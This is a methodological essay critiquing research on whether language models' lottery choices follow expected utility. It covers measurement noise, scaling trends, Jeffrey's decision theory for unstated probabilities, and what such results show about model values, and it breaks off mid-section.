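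Lotteries with overlapping outcomes can show whether a large error comes from a curved utility scale or from misuse of the odds. Suppose a model responds to the odds half as much as it should on the fitted scale. It would value even a 1% chance of a horse, with a mug otherwise, at about 0.77, and a coin flip between a kayak and a mug at 0.50. A curve fitted to the mug and horse lotteries would then rank the coin flip below the 1% chance of a horse. But the same curve would equate a certain kayak with a 17% chance of a horse, so under expected utility the coin flip should be worth about an 8% chance. This contradiction shows that the model is misusing the odds.

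Prospect theory would correct the error by adjusting the probabilities instead of the utilities. In the example, the coin flip between mug and horse would also equal the kayak in value if the model gave a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of one third. The two corrections make similar predictions. For a coin flip between kayak and mug, the curve predicts 0.44 and the adjusted probability predicts 0.33. Researchers would need many lotteries to detect this difference reliably, but it matters because only the curve is consistent with expected utility.

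The curve is a stricter version of the earlier suggestion to solve for the outcome utilities that best fit the lotteries. With 500 outcomes, solving for each utility separately means estimating hundreds of numbers, and the new utilities may not keep the original order. A curve with one or two adjustable numbers keeps that order and uses the riskless choices as far as possible, so it is much less likely to fit noise.

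### Why a small error is harder to dismiss

Defenders of the original test can reply that a small error is still informative. If there is no reason to expect the noise-based and lottery-based scales to agree, a model whose lottery utilities match the averages has passed a harder test than expected utility alone requires. A large error has at least two possible explanations, since the model may violate expected utility or the scales may differ. A small error, on lotteries that can distinguish expected utility from simple rules, suggests that the model approximately follows expected utility and that the two scales approximately agree.

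There is also a plausible reason lottery choices might match expected utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* assumes that the internal scores a model gives to its possible answers are a linear function of utility. The gap between the scores for "A" and "B" determines how reliably the model chooses A. If the score for a lottery also reflected its expected utility, the same scores would produce both the noise in riskless choices and the response to odds. The study assumes this relationship, but a consistently small expected-utility error would be evidence for it.

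Agreement on a narrow set of lotteries could still be a coincidence, because two mistakes can cancel. Suppose that the horse's true risky utility is 2 instead of 3, that utilities in between follow the curve from the table, and that the model overweights good outcomes, treating a 50% chance as 67%. It would value the coin flip between mug and horse at almost exactly 1.5, so the error would be close to zero even though both claims are false. But the same model would value a coin flip between kayak and mug at about 0.61 instead of the predicted 0.50, so testing a wider range of outcomes would reveal the mistakes.

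The defence therefore holds when the error is small by a meaningful standard. The lowest values on the published chart don't yet meet that condition, because a model that ignored the odds might score just as well, even if the scales implied different ways of weighing a risk.

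## How the error changes with model capability

A steady fall in the expected-utility error from weak language models to strong ones would be informative even without baselines. Mazeika and colleagues report such a fall. They plot each model's error against its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects, and find a correlation of −0.874 (reported as −87.4%).

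### The models behind the trend

On the chart, errors fall from about 1.0 to about 0.3 as MMLU scores rise from about 50% to nearly 90%. If the models are spread evenly over those ranges, the trend line drops by about 0.15 for every ten points of MMLU, and a typical model lies about 0.1 above or below it.

Mazeika and colleagues write that they ran their experiments on 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones. Their appendix lists 33 chat models used for "most experiments", and they don't say which 23 they mean. The 23 seem to include the 21 models in another of their charts, which compares the utilities of different models. Those are seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, eight Llama models with 1 to 405 billion, three Gemma 2 models, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Eighteen of them are open-weight, as in the text, and adding the two other proprietary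 models in the appendix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, makes 23.

Chance is a poor explanation for the trend. If the 23 models were independent, the correlation of −0.874 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.95 to −0.72. But models from one family are not independent, because the developer trains them on similar data with similar methods. Something in Qwen2.5's training that happens to bring lottery choices closer to the predictions could affect seven points on the chart. If the 23 models carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval widens to between −0.97 and −0.54, which is still clearly negative.

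Looking at the seven Qwen2.5 models separately would show the effect of size more clearly than the full chart does, because they differ in number of parameters but share much of their training recipe. If size made no difference, the chance of the error falling at every step from the smallest model to the largest would be 1 in 5,040. Mazeika and colleagues report only the correlation across all the models.

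The correlation also doesn't show over what range of MMLU scores the error falls. Suppose the error dropped in a straight line from 1.0 at an MMLU score of 50% to 0.4 at 70%, then stayed there. With scores spread evenly from 50% to 90%, the correlation would be −0.89, slightly stronger than the published one. A strong correlation is therefore possible even if the error doesn't fall at all among the better half of the models, so it is weak evidence that the error will keep falling in later ones.

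### Three meanings of "scale"

Mazeika and colleagues say the error falls "with model scale" and elsewhere refer to "larger LLMs". Scale could mean the number of parameters in a model, the computation used to train it, or its score on a test, but the chart shows only the test score.

These measures often rank models differently. When Mazeika and colleagues sort their models by MMLU, Llama 2 13B comes below Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has about a ninth as many parameters, and Gemma 2 27B comes below Qwen2.5 14B. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size but have different scores. Training computation depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much computation as a larger one trained on little.

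MMLU is a practical choice because it allows all the models to be compared on one scale, including proprietary models whose developers don't disclose their size. Models that answer more of its exam questions correctly have lower errors, but this result doesn't show whether extra parameters, more training text or better chat training is responsible, because the newer families in the sample differ from the older ones in all three.

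Part of the correlation could also come from skill at handling lettered options, since every question in both MMLU and the lottery test asks the model to pick one. A model that has trouble connecting an option's content to its letter, or that favours one position, will lose marks on MMLU and also give unreliable answers in the lottery test. Researchers could check this by using a measure of capability that doesn't involve lettered options, such as success at writing working code.

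### Noise as a rival explanation

The most serious alternative explanation is that weak models' utilities are harder to measure. Noise in either the lottery utility or the predicted utility increases the difference between them, so if weak models give noisier answers, their errors will be larger even when they treat risk exactly as expected utility requires.

Weak models do give noisier answers, by every measure Mazeika and colleagues report:

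| Measure | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Expected-utility error | −87.4% |
| Average confidence | 87.3% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a preference cycle | −78.7% |
| Utility-model accuracy | 75.6% |

Average confidence, which reflects how one-sided a model's answers are, follows MMLU just as closely as the lottery error does.

Even a perfect expected utility maximizer would have a positive error, because its utilities are estimated with noise and the score averages absolute differences, so positive and negative misses don't cancel. If the model's lottery utilities have a standard error of 0.2 and the utilities of the sure outcomes are known exactly, the average error is 0.80 × 0.2, or 0.16. If the utilities of the sure outcomes also have a standard error of 0.2, the average error for coin flips rises to about 0.20. Adding more lotteries makes the estimate of this average error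 more precise but doesn't reduce the error itself.

The error floor is higher for weak models. Twenty answers measure a choice share about equally precisely for any model whose answers are mixed, but a weak model's true utilities are close together compared with the randomness in its choices. Standardizing the utilities stretches this narrow range to the same width as other models' ranges, which also increases the measurement error.

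The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the floor. The accuracy chart starts at about 65% for the weakest models, and GPT-4o's utilities predict 92% of held-out choices. The table shows the average error that sampling noise alone would produce at each accuracy if the model valued every coin flip at exactly its expected utility. The estimates assume standardized utilities, the same variance for every option, 20 independent answers per comparison and 36 comparisons for each sure outcome.

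| Comparisons per lottery | Model with 65% accuracy | Model with 92% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

If each lottery had as many comparisons as a sure outcome, noise would make the error fall by about 0.3 between the weakest and strongest models, a little under half of the published fall. If each lottery had only five comparisons, noise could produce the whole published fall. Mazeika and colleagues don't state how many comparisons each lottery had, so the published fall might mostly reflect better handling of risk or mostly better measurement.

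In every row, though, noise produces an error well below 0.3 for the stronger model. The remaining error in the best models therefore probably comes from something else, such as a real departure from expected utility, a mismatch between the noise-based and lottery-based scales, or poorly measured distances between far-apart outcomes.

Some of the noise doesn't come from sampling. GPT-4o's average confidence is 90.3%. If random variation were the only source of error, answers that one-sided would leave its utilities right on about 97% of random held-out pairs, but the actual figure is 92%. Many of the misses are probably stable quirks, in which GPT-4o consistently favours one outcome over another that ranks higher on the overall scale. Asking the same question more often doesn't remove these quirks. One or two of them could misplace a lottery that is compared with only a few other options,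 so the floor for GPT-4o may be somewhat higher than the table suggests.

Even if noise explained the whole trend, the chart would still show that weak models have hardly any stable utilities for a lottery to match. But Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "adherence to the expected utility property strengthens", which requires the lottery choices of more capable models to follow their utilities more closely, not just a clearer measurement of the same behaviour.

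### Separating noise from improvement

One check needs only the numbers that Mazeika and colleagues already have for each model. They could ask whether MMLU still predicts the error among models with the same utility-model accuracy. Write e for the error, m for the MMLU score and a for the accuracy. The correlation between e and m after controlling for a is

r(e,m | a) = [r(e,m) − r(e,a) r(m,a)] / √[(1 − r(e,a)²)(1 − r(m,a)²)]

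Two of the three correlations on the right are public: r(e,m) is −0.874 and r(m,a) is 0.756. The third, between error and accuracy, is not public, but if both charts cover the same models, the remaining correlation must be at least as strong as −0.67. It equals −0.67 when error and accuracy correlate at about −0.86. Accuracy therefore can't account for the whole trend, at least if the relationships are roughly linear.

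Average confidence is a tougher control because it correlates with MMLU at 0.873. The correlation left after controlling for it could be anywhere from strong to almost zero, depending on how strongly confidence correlates with the error. Confidence is also arguably the more relevant control. The noise in standardized utilities depends on how far apart a model's utilities are relative to the randomness in its choices, and confidence reflects this more directly than accuracy does. With only 23 models, however, three closely related measures would be hard to separate.

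To remove sampling noise from the error, researchers could divide each model's comparisons into two random halves and fit all the utilities separately to each half. Each half would give a signed error for every lottery. The noise in the two halves is independent, so multiplying each lottery's two errors and averaging the products over all lotteries leaves only the part of the error that both halves share. The square root of this average is a typical error without the sampling noise. For a perfect expected utility maximizer, the average product would be close to zero at any level of noise.

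The halves should contain different pairs, so that a quirk of one pair affects only one half. The researchers should also collect the halves at different times, in case GPT-4o-mini settles into temporary states, as the critic of the $30 question reported.

Resampling can show how uncertain each model's error is. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does this for a measure of how decisive a model's preferences are. It draws 1,000 resamples of the items, refits the utilities on each, and uses the same resamples for every model so that differences between models are easier to detect. It also reads the probabilities a model assigns to the two answers instead of sampling answer letters, which removes the noise from sampling only 20 answers. Researchers can read these probabilities from any open-weight model, and most models in the sample are open-weight.

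Simulation is the most complete check. For each of the 23 models, researchers would create an artificial respondent with that model's utilities and choice noise, have it value every lottery at its expected utility, and put it through the whole procedure. Subtracting the respondent's error from the model's own error would leave the part that noise can't explain, and plotting that difference against MMLU would show whether the trend remains. The researchers would first have to shrink the weak models' fitted utilities towards the average, because those utilities already include noise, which makes them look more spread out than they are.

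The data from such a study might not settle the question for some models. Helzner reports a similar problem with his graded measure of how sensitive choices are to expected utility, which he applied to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One quantity in his statistical model was recoverable in principle, but it could not be estimated precisely from a realistic number of choices.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

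No one seems to have published results of the lottery test for models released in 2025 or 2026, including reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Cost may be one reason, because the default settings require 179,300 answers per model for the sure outcomes alone. That is cheap when each answer is a single letter, but expensive when a few hundred words of reasoning come first. MMLU would also be a poor measure of the newest models' capability, because the strongest models in the original sample already scored close to 90%, which leaves little room for higher scores.

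Several studies have repeated the earlier step of fitting utilities to choices between sure outcomes. The fits in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* all had a held-out accuracy above 85%, but each covered a single subject area with at most 168 outcomes, which is easier than ranking outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroid impacts. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured what they call functional wellbeing, which is how good or bad a model's experiences are for it, judged by its behaviour. They found that several independent measures of it agreed more closely in larger models. Their Thurstonian fit reached an accuracy of 84.6%, according to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether language models have feelings.

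These results suggest that a single utility scale still describes choices between sure outcomes fairly well. They don't show how newer models value lotteries.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* is more closely related to risk, because its models chose between portfolios that differed in risk and expected return. But a model could avoid the riskier portfolios and still score perfectly on the lottery test, as with the caution about money discussed earlier, so these choices don't show whether the error has risen or fallen.

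Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) most clearly challenge the idea that coherence improves with capability, in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the outcomes used by Mazeika's team and varied one property of each to make a "ladder" of seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model has coherent preferences, it should choose a better version of an outcome over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that statement. Their main measure is the percentage of ladder-and-statement combinations in which this holds across all seven versions.

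| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The mid-sized model was the most coherent in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than both larger models without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge from capability, and that reasoning seems to matter more than scale.

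Their evidence is a good reason not to extend the 2024 trend line to newer models, but it doesn't overturn the original result. It comes from a small sample of three models from one family that differ in size, whereas the original chart compares models from many families by test score. The measure also counts one small dip among seven win rates as a failure, so random variation alone can cause many failures when the true win rates are close together. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes automatically, because win rates of zero never fall. A model could therefore score better because its answers are more one-sided, without having more coherent values. Ajayi and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and add measures of the overall trend along each ladder.

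Ajayi and colleagues' design would also work well for lotteries. The lotteries suggested earlier, between a horse and a kayak at different odds, form a natural ladder. Researchers could have the model compare each one with the same sure outcomes and check that the lottery's win rate never falls as the chance of the preferred prize rises. Ajayi and colleagues needed one language model to write their ladders and another to confirm that each step was an improvement, but the order of a probability ladder follows from the tested model's own preference between the two prizes.

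### What changes when a model reasons first

Mazeika and colleagues told the models in the main experiments to reply with a single letter, so the models could not reason in writing first. In the online discussion of the paper, Mazeika wrote that letting a model reason before answering brings its "exchange rates" much closer to 1. An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a model would give up for a unit of another. For instance, GPT-4o's single-letter answers imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika compared answers given without and with reasoning to fast and deliberate thinking in people, and suggested that the value a model assigns to a state of the world depends on how much computation it can use to consider that state.

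A change in exchange rates is a change in the distances between utilities. To calculate the rates, the researchers fit a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people from each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for each country. If a is 0.3 for both countries, an exchange rate of ten to one means that the utility of saving one Japanese person is 0.3 × ln(10), or about 0.69, higher than that of saving one American, while at one to one the two utilities are equal.

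The lottery test could give badly misleading results if researchers let the model reason about the lotteries but not about the sure outcomes. Suppose that, without reasoning, the model assigns a utility of 0 to saving one American and 0.69 to saving one Japanese person. The predicted utility of a coin flip between the two is about 0.35. Suppose also that, with reasoning, the model assigns 0.69 to both and follows expected utility exactly, so it values the coin flip at 0.69. The measured error is about 0.35, as large as the best models' errors on the published chart, and it comes entirely from mixing two sets of utilities.

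Researchers might well make this mistake, since single-letter answers let them rank hundreds of sure outcomes with little compute, and reasoning seems more appropriate for lotteries because they involve arithmetic. To avoid it, they should use the same mode for sure outcomes and lotteries, and report the errors for each mode separately. The prompt and the setting should match too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes its preferences between countries. It sets the utility of "no change" to zero in every context, which gives the scales a common reference point. A comparison between modes could do the same, although the scales could still have different units.

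Even with the same setting, reasoning models may reason longer about lotteries than about sure outcomes, because many of them control the length of their own reasoning. A model may answer "horse or kayak" at once but write several paragraphs about a 70% chance of a horse. Researchers could record the length of the reasoning for every answer and check whether the error is larger for lotteries that get much more reasoning than the sure outcomes they contain.

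Reasoning can also make the distances between utilities harder to measure. If it makes a model's choices more consistent, fewer pairs will have the mixed answers that the Thurstonian fit depends on. Reading the answer probabilities directly doesn't solve this, because by the end of a chain of thought the model usually gives one letter a probability close to 1. The useful variation is between chains of thought, so researchers would have to generate many for each pair. They would also need more pairs whose options are nearly equal in value than the original experiments used. Otherwise, the fitted distances would be least reliable for the most capable models.

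## Lotteries whose probabilities are not stated

In the second version of their test, Mazeika and colleagues use implicit lotteries, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, which could happen with any of several nominees. The prompt names the event but gives no odds, so any estimate of each candidate's chances has to come from the language model. The researchers compare the event's utility with the average utility across the individual candidates, and report that the two are roughly equal.

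### A weaker trend and a stronger claim

The expected-utility error for implicit lotteries also falls as MMLU scores rise, but the correlation is weaker, at −0.676 compared with −0.874 for standard lotteries. MMLU scores therefore account for about 46% of the variation in the error between models, rather than the 76% for standard lotteries. The 95% confidence interval for the implicit-lottery correlation is −0.85 to −0.37 if the 23 models are independent. If they carry only as much information as ten independent models, it is −0.92 to −0.08, which barely excludes zero.

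Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models rely on more than a "plug-and-chug" approach to probabilities, and that they seem to build the underlying events into their utilities. The prompt states no probabilities, so the models can't be plugging stated numbers into a formula. The claim about underlying events, however, requires evidence that a model gives more weight to the candidates who are more likely to win. As with standard lotteries, a falling error is weak evidence of this, because blending could also produce it.

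The result is harder to check than the one for standard lotteries. When a prompt gives a 50% chance of $100, Mazeika and colleagues can use the same 50% to calculate the predicted utility. For an election, they need probabilities from another source, which neither the main text nor the appendices identify. They also don't state how many events they used, which cases they listed for each event, or whether those cases covered every way the event could happen. The 2028 election is their only example of an event whose utility they compare with an average.

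The source of the probabilities affects what the error measures. If the researchers took them from forecasts or their own judgement, the error depends partly on whether the model agrees with them. If they asked the model, the error measures how consistent its utilities are with its own beliefs. If they chose whatever probabilities gave the smallest error, any event whose utility lay between those of its best and worst cases would have zero error.

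### Jeffrey's averaging rule

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem starts from lotteries with given probabilities, so it is an awkward basis for a test about elections. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that suits them better in *The Logic of Decision* (second edition, 1983). It assigns both a probability and a desirability to the same objects, which are propositions such as "a Democrat wins". Desirability is Jeffrey's term for utility. The desirability of a proposition is the utility the agent expects if the proposition is true. When A and B can't both be true, it follows that

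U(A or B) = [P(A) U(A) + P(B) U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Repeating this step for an event E with cases c₁ to cₙ gives

U(E) = Σ P(cᵢ | E) U(cᵢ)

P(cᵢ | E) is the probability of a case given that the event happens. The cases must be mutually exclusive and together cover every way the event could happen. The formula is the expected utility property with an event in place of a lottery, so it is the rule that the implicit test checks. Mazeika and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the statistician Leonard Savage, but not Jeffrey.

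The weights must be probabilities given that the event happens, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose three Democrats have a 27%, 13.5% and 4.5% chance of becoming president, so the party has a 45% chance overall. Dividing these chances by 45% gives the correct weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Using the original chances would in effect add a 55% chance of an outcome with a utility of zero, and zero is an arbitrary point on the scale.

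Jeffrey's rule also fits the prompt, which presents its options as observations about the world. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey's utilities measure how strongly the news of an act indicates that good results will follow. One section of *The Logic of Decision* is about preferences between news items. When critics questioned the prompt, Mazeika's team replied that it had meant the options as news. A model can prefer one election result to another without being able to affect the election, just as people can prefer sun to rain tomorrow without being able to affect the weather.

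The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory has little force here, because the model compares states of the world and isn't offered any acts. The objection is that news value can be a bad guide to action, since an act can be a sign of good results without causing them.

Jeffrey's theory also accounts for the baseline problem, in which a model that already believes cancer has been cured gives little value to news of the cure. An event and its opposite cover every possibility, so their weighted average must equal the utility of learning nothing new:

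U(no news) = P(E) U(E) + P(not E) U(not E)

Suppose a world with a cure for cancer is 2 units better than one without. News of a cure is then worth 0.02 units more than no news for a model that already gives the cure a 99% probability, and 1.98 units more for a model that gives it a 1% probability. Two models can therefore assign the same value to a cure and still have very different fitted utilities for the sentence announcing it.

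### An event that misses both averages

In an invented example, only three Democrats could win in 2028, and the model has these beliefs and utilities:

| Winner | Probability, given that a Democrat wins | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Candidate B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Candidate C | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Jeffrey's rule gives "a Democrat wins" a utility of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.70. The plain average of the three utilities, which ignores the candidates' chances like the midpoint rule does, is 0.40.

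Now suppose the model's choices give the event a fitted utility of 0.55, halfway between the weighted average of 0.70 and the plain average of 0.40. The expected-utility error is 0.15, but a model that ignored the candidates' chances would explain the fitted utility just as well as one that weighted them correctly. Also reporting the distance to the plain average would at least reveal this tie.

A better-chosen event could distinguish a model that follows Jeffrey's rule from one that takes a plain average. The model could compare "either A or C wins" with "B wins". The plain average of the utilities for A and C is 0.40, the same as B's utility, so a model that averages them would be indifferent. Under Jeffrey's rule, the utility of "either A or C wins" is (0.6 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.7, or about 0.83, because A is six times as likely as C. A model that follows the rule would clearly prefer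 "either A or C wins" to "B wins".

The comparison works because A and C are far apart in utility. Real candidates from the same party may be much closer in utility, since many consequences of a win depend on the party. If the candidates' utilities are independent draws with a standard deviation of 1, the plain average differs from the weighted one by a mean of 0.28 at these odds. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the difference shrinks to about 0.09, and nearly any set of weights would predict the event well.

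The published errors for implicit lotteries are no higher than those for standard ones, even though the model has to supply the probabilities itself. The chart's axis runs from 0.2 to 0.9 for implicit lotteries, compared with 0.3 to 1.0 for standard ones. The cases of an event such as a Democratic win may be more alike than the outcomes in a standard lottery, which would make the event easier to predict. This seems more likely than models handling unstated odds better than stated ones.

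### What a large error can mean

An error for a standard lottery can come from noise, from a utility scale with the wrong spacing, or from a failure to weight outcomes by their probabilities. An implicit lottery adds errors about beliefs. In the example, at least four different problems could explain why the event's utility is 0.55 when the researchers predicted 0.70:

- The researchers used the wrong probabilities. If the model actually gives the candidates chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, its weighted average is exactly 0.55.
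- The list leaves out some cases. If there is a 20% chance that the winning Democrat is someone else, and those other candidates have an average utility of −0.05, the correct prediction is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × (−0.05), which is also 0.55.
- The model's beliefs are incoherent. Asked about each candidate separately, it might give them chances of 70%, 50% and 30%, which add up to 150%. Scaling these down in proportion gives a prediction of 0.56, while subtracting the same amount from each gives 0.64. Jeffrey's rule has no single prediction for such a model.
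- The model doesn't average correctly. It may believe the original 60%, 30% and 10% but respond to those chances only half as much as it should, which puts the event halfway between 0.40 and 0.70.

Only the last of these is a failure to combine coherent beliefs and utilities correctly. If the researchers' probabilities were wrong or their list was incomplete, the model could follow Jeffrey's rule perfectly and still get a large error.

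Wrong probabilities are a serious risk with elections because the model's information can be years out of date. Mazeika and colleagues note that Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge cutoff is 1 December 2023. A forecast made in 2025 would be a poor guide to the probabilities this model assigns to outcomes in 2028, because the 2024 election came after its cutoff. Models with different cutoffs could assign different probabilities, so using one set for all of them could produce differences in the error that are unrelated to how they handle risk.

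Researchers can also easily choose the wrong kind of probability. Suppose the three candidates have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being nominated, and would then win the general election with probabilities of 54%, 45% and 22.5%. Multiplying gives the earlier 27%, 13.5% and 4.5%, and so the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the researchers used the nomination chances as weights instead, they would predict 0.58. An event fitted at 0.55 would then appear to follow the rule closely, with an error of 0.03, while a model that follows the rule perfectly, at 0.70, would have an error of 0.12.

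Missing cases are hard to avoid several years before an election, when dozens of people might run. The simplest remedy is to add "another Democrat wins" to the list and fit its utility like any other option's. Researchers could also test an event against its opposite, since "a Democrat wins" and "a Democrat does not win" cover every case. This test would require a third option that gives no news about the election, and its utility should equal the weighted average of the other two.

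### Similar descriptions, similar utilities

A small error could also occur without any averaging, if the model gives similar utilities to descriptions that are similar in meaning. "A Democrat wins the presidency in 2028" is very similar in meaning to a sentence saying that a particular Democrat wins. Such a model would therefore give the event a utility close to those of its cases without considering who was likely to win.

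Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues makes this plausible. They gave models one outcome description at a time and recorded the hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of those numbers, to predict each outcome's mean and variance in the Thurstonian model. The probes predicted choices hardly better than chance in the smallest models, but in larger models their accuracy approached that of the ordinary fitted utilities.

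So a larger model's hidden states for a description contain a good deal of information about the utility it assigns to the outcome described, even with no alternative to compare it with. Because the probe is linear, it will predict similar utilities for "a Democrat wins" and for the individual candidates winning if the model's hidden states for them are close. This resemblance could also explain why the error falls with capability, because more capable models have more informative hidden states.

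The probe results don't rule out genuine averaging, and both explanations can be true at once. Suppose the hidden states for the event were a weighted average of those for its cases. A linear probe would then predict a utility for the event that was the same weighted average of the cases' utilities. This would match Jeffrey's rule if the weights were the candidates' chances of winning. But the weights might instead reflect how often each name appears alongside "Democrat" in the training text. Famous politicians often have better chances, so these weights could still be fairly close to the chances of winning.

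To tell these explanations apart, researchers could change the candidates' chances without changing the description of the event, for instance by beginning the prompt with "Candidate A has withdrawn from the race". If the ratio of B's chances to C's stays the same, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the event's predicted utility falls from 0.70 to 0.25. If resemblance explains the event's utility, there is no reason to expect this fall, and mentioning A might even raise the utility towards A's. Researchers should also refit the utilities of B and C with the same opening sentence, in case the news changes how the model values them.

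The experiment on states as means to an end gives some evidence that resemblance alone does not explain the models' utilities. The mismatch fell as models became more capable when the probabilities were realistic (a correlation of −55.6%), but not when they were unrealistic (13.4%). If the descriptions of the starting states left out the odds, as the labels in the published diagram do, the models' utilities must reflect something about which results usually follow from which actions.

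But resemblance might also explain part of this. "Bob works hard to get a promotion" resembles the good ending because both involve a promotion, while "Bob does not work for a promotion" is closer to failure. A model that matched each starting state to the more similar ending would favour the realistic probabilities without estimating any. A better test would use a scenario in which hard work usually backfires, for reasons within the model's knowledge.

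### Asking the model for its own probabilities

The best way to deal with belief errors is to measure the model's beliefs separately. In new conversations that don't mention preferences, researchers could ask how likely each candidate is to win, given that a Democrat wins. They should include "another Democrat" as an option, repeat the questions with different wording and orders, and check that the probabilities add up to roughly 100%. They could then combine these probabilities with the fitted utilities of the cases to predict the event's utility.

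With p for the model's own conditional probabilities and q for those the researchers would otherwise have used, the signed error splits into two parts:

U(E) − Σ qᵢ U(cᵢ) = [U(E) − Σ pᵢ U(cᵢ)] + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) U(cᵢ)

The expression in brackets measures how far the model departs from averaging the utilities using its own beliefs, and the last term measures the effect of the difference in beliefs. For the model that gave the candidates chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, the expression in brackets is zero and the last term is −0.15, so the whole error comes from the difference in beliefs.

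The researchers should also compare the model's own probabilities with equal weights and with the same probabilities assigned to the wrong candidates. Swapping the chances of A and C in the original example lowers the prediction from 0.70 to 0.10. If the correct assignment gives better predictions than both alternatives across many events, the model's utilities probably reflect how likely it thinks each case is.

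Researchers could infer the probabilities from the model's choices by assuming that it values bets at their expected utility, but that assumption is what they want to test. *The Logic of Decision* has a chapter on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who showed how to derive probabilities from desirabilities. Suppose the model's utility is 0.2 for a kayak and 1.0 for a horse, and a researcher asks it to value a bet that pays a horse if A becomes president and a kayak otherwise. If the model values the bet at 0.416, the implied probability that A becomes president is (0.416 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2), or 27%.

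A deeper difficulty for Jeffrey's theory is that an agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function, as Steele and Stefánsson (2025) note in *Notes to Decision Theory*. Suppose the model in the example gave the candidates probabilities of 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15 and utilities of 1.0, 0.55 and −0.2. It would rank "A wins", "either A or C wins" and every other combination of the three in the same order as before. According to *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey thought that probabilities could not be separated from utilities.

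The Thurstonian fit avoids this ambiguity by fixing the distances between utilities, but only if those distances are correct. Asking the model directly for probabilities provides evidence that doesn't depend on the utility scale, but the model may report one set of probabilities and choose as if it believed another. If it follows its stated beliefs, its valuation of an event should change when new information changes those beliefs. Researchers could therefore ask for the probabilities before and after a candidate withdraws and compare the change in them with the change in the event's utility.

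Researchers could avoid most of these problems by using events with known odds. An option might read "You receive a horse if two fair dice total ten or more, and a kayak otherwise". The prompt doesn't state a probability, but six of the 36 possible rolls give the horse, so the chance is 1/6. The predicted utility is 1/6 × 1.0 + 5/6 × 0.2, or 0.33, well below the midpoint of 0.60. The two outcomes cover every case, and the odds don't depend on a forecast, as they would for an election. The researchers could also offer the same gamble with "a 1/6 chance" instead of the dice. If a model valued the stated version correctly but not the dice version, its difficulty would be in working out the odds.

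## What a small error shows about a model's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues use the falling errors to support a broader argument about how language models are changing. They write that models "increasingly exhibit the hallmarks of expected utility maximizers" as they grow in scale, and they conclude from all their experiments together that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". They go further in the paper's opening diagram, where they write that AIs "are acquiring their own goals and values".

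Other passages are more careful. One claims only that language models have meaningful values "in a decision-theoretic sense". An appendix describes utilities as a coordinate system for whatever values an agent holds. It adds that for a model that isn't an agent, the question is whether any coherent utility function could account for its outputs. Such a function could exist even if the model had no goals.

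### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppose a model's lottery utilities matched the predictions closely on a well-designed list of lotteries. A reader might draw any of these conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. Researchers can predict the model's answers about lotteries from its answers about sure outcomes.
2. The model weights each outcome by its probability.
3. A single evaluation of the outcomes produces both sets of answers.
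4. The model acts to bring about the outcomes it values most.

The expected-utility error directly measures how accurate the predictions are. It is evidence of probability weighting only if it is clearly lower than the error of a model that ignores the odds, and the published errors don't show that it is.

A small error is only indirect evidence that a model uses a single evaluation for both sure outcomes and lotteries. The model might have learned to prefer horses to kayaks from one kind of text, and to prefer a high chance of getting a horse to a low one from another. If people with similar tastes wrote both kinds of text, the two preferences would agree even though nothing in the model connects them.

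Researchers could test for a connection by changing how the model evaluates sure outcomes and checking whether its lottery choices change accordingly. Mazeika and colleagues already have a suitable method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They don't report the retrained model's expected-utility error. Suppose similar training, with no lotteries in it, lowered the utility of a horse by 1 and left the utility of a kayak unchanged. If the model uses the same evaluation for sure outcomes and lotteries, the utility of a lottery with a 70% chance of the horse and a 30% chance of the kayak should fall by 0.7.

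The error has almost no bearing on whether the model acts to maximize its utility, because the model never receives a horse or does anything to get one. Mazeika's team ran other experiments that test this more directly.

### Do models value means for their ends?

Their 20 scenarios about means and ends, such as the one about Bob's promotion, test whether a model values a situation for what is likely to follow from it. If P is the reward for being promoted and B the reward for burning out, the value function is

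V(works hard) = 0.7 P + 0.3 B

V(doesn't work hard) = 0.2 P + 0.8 B

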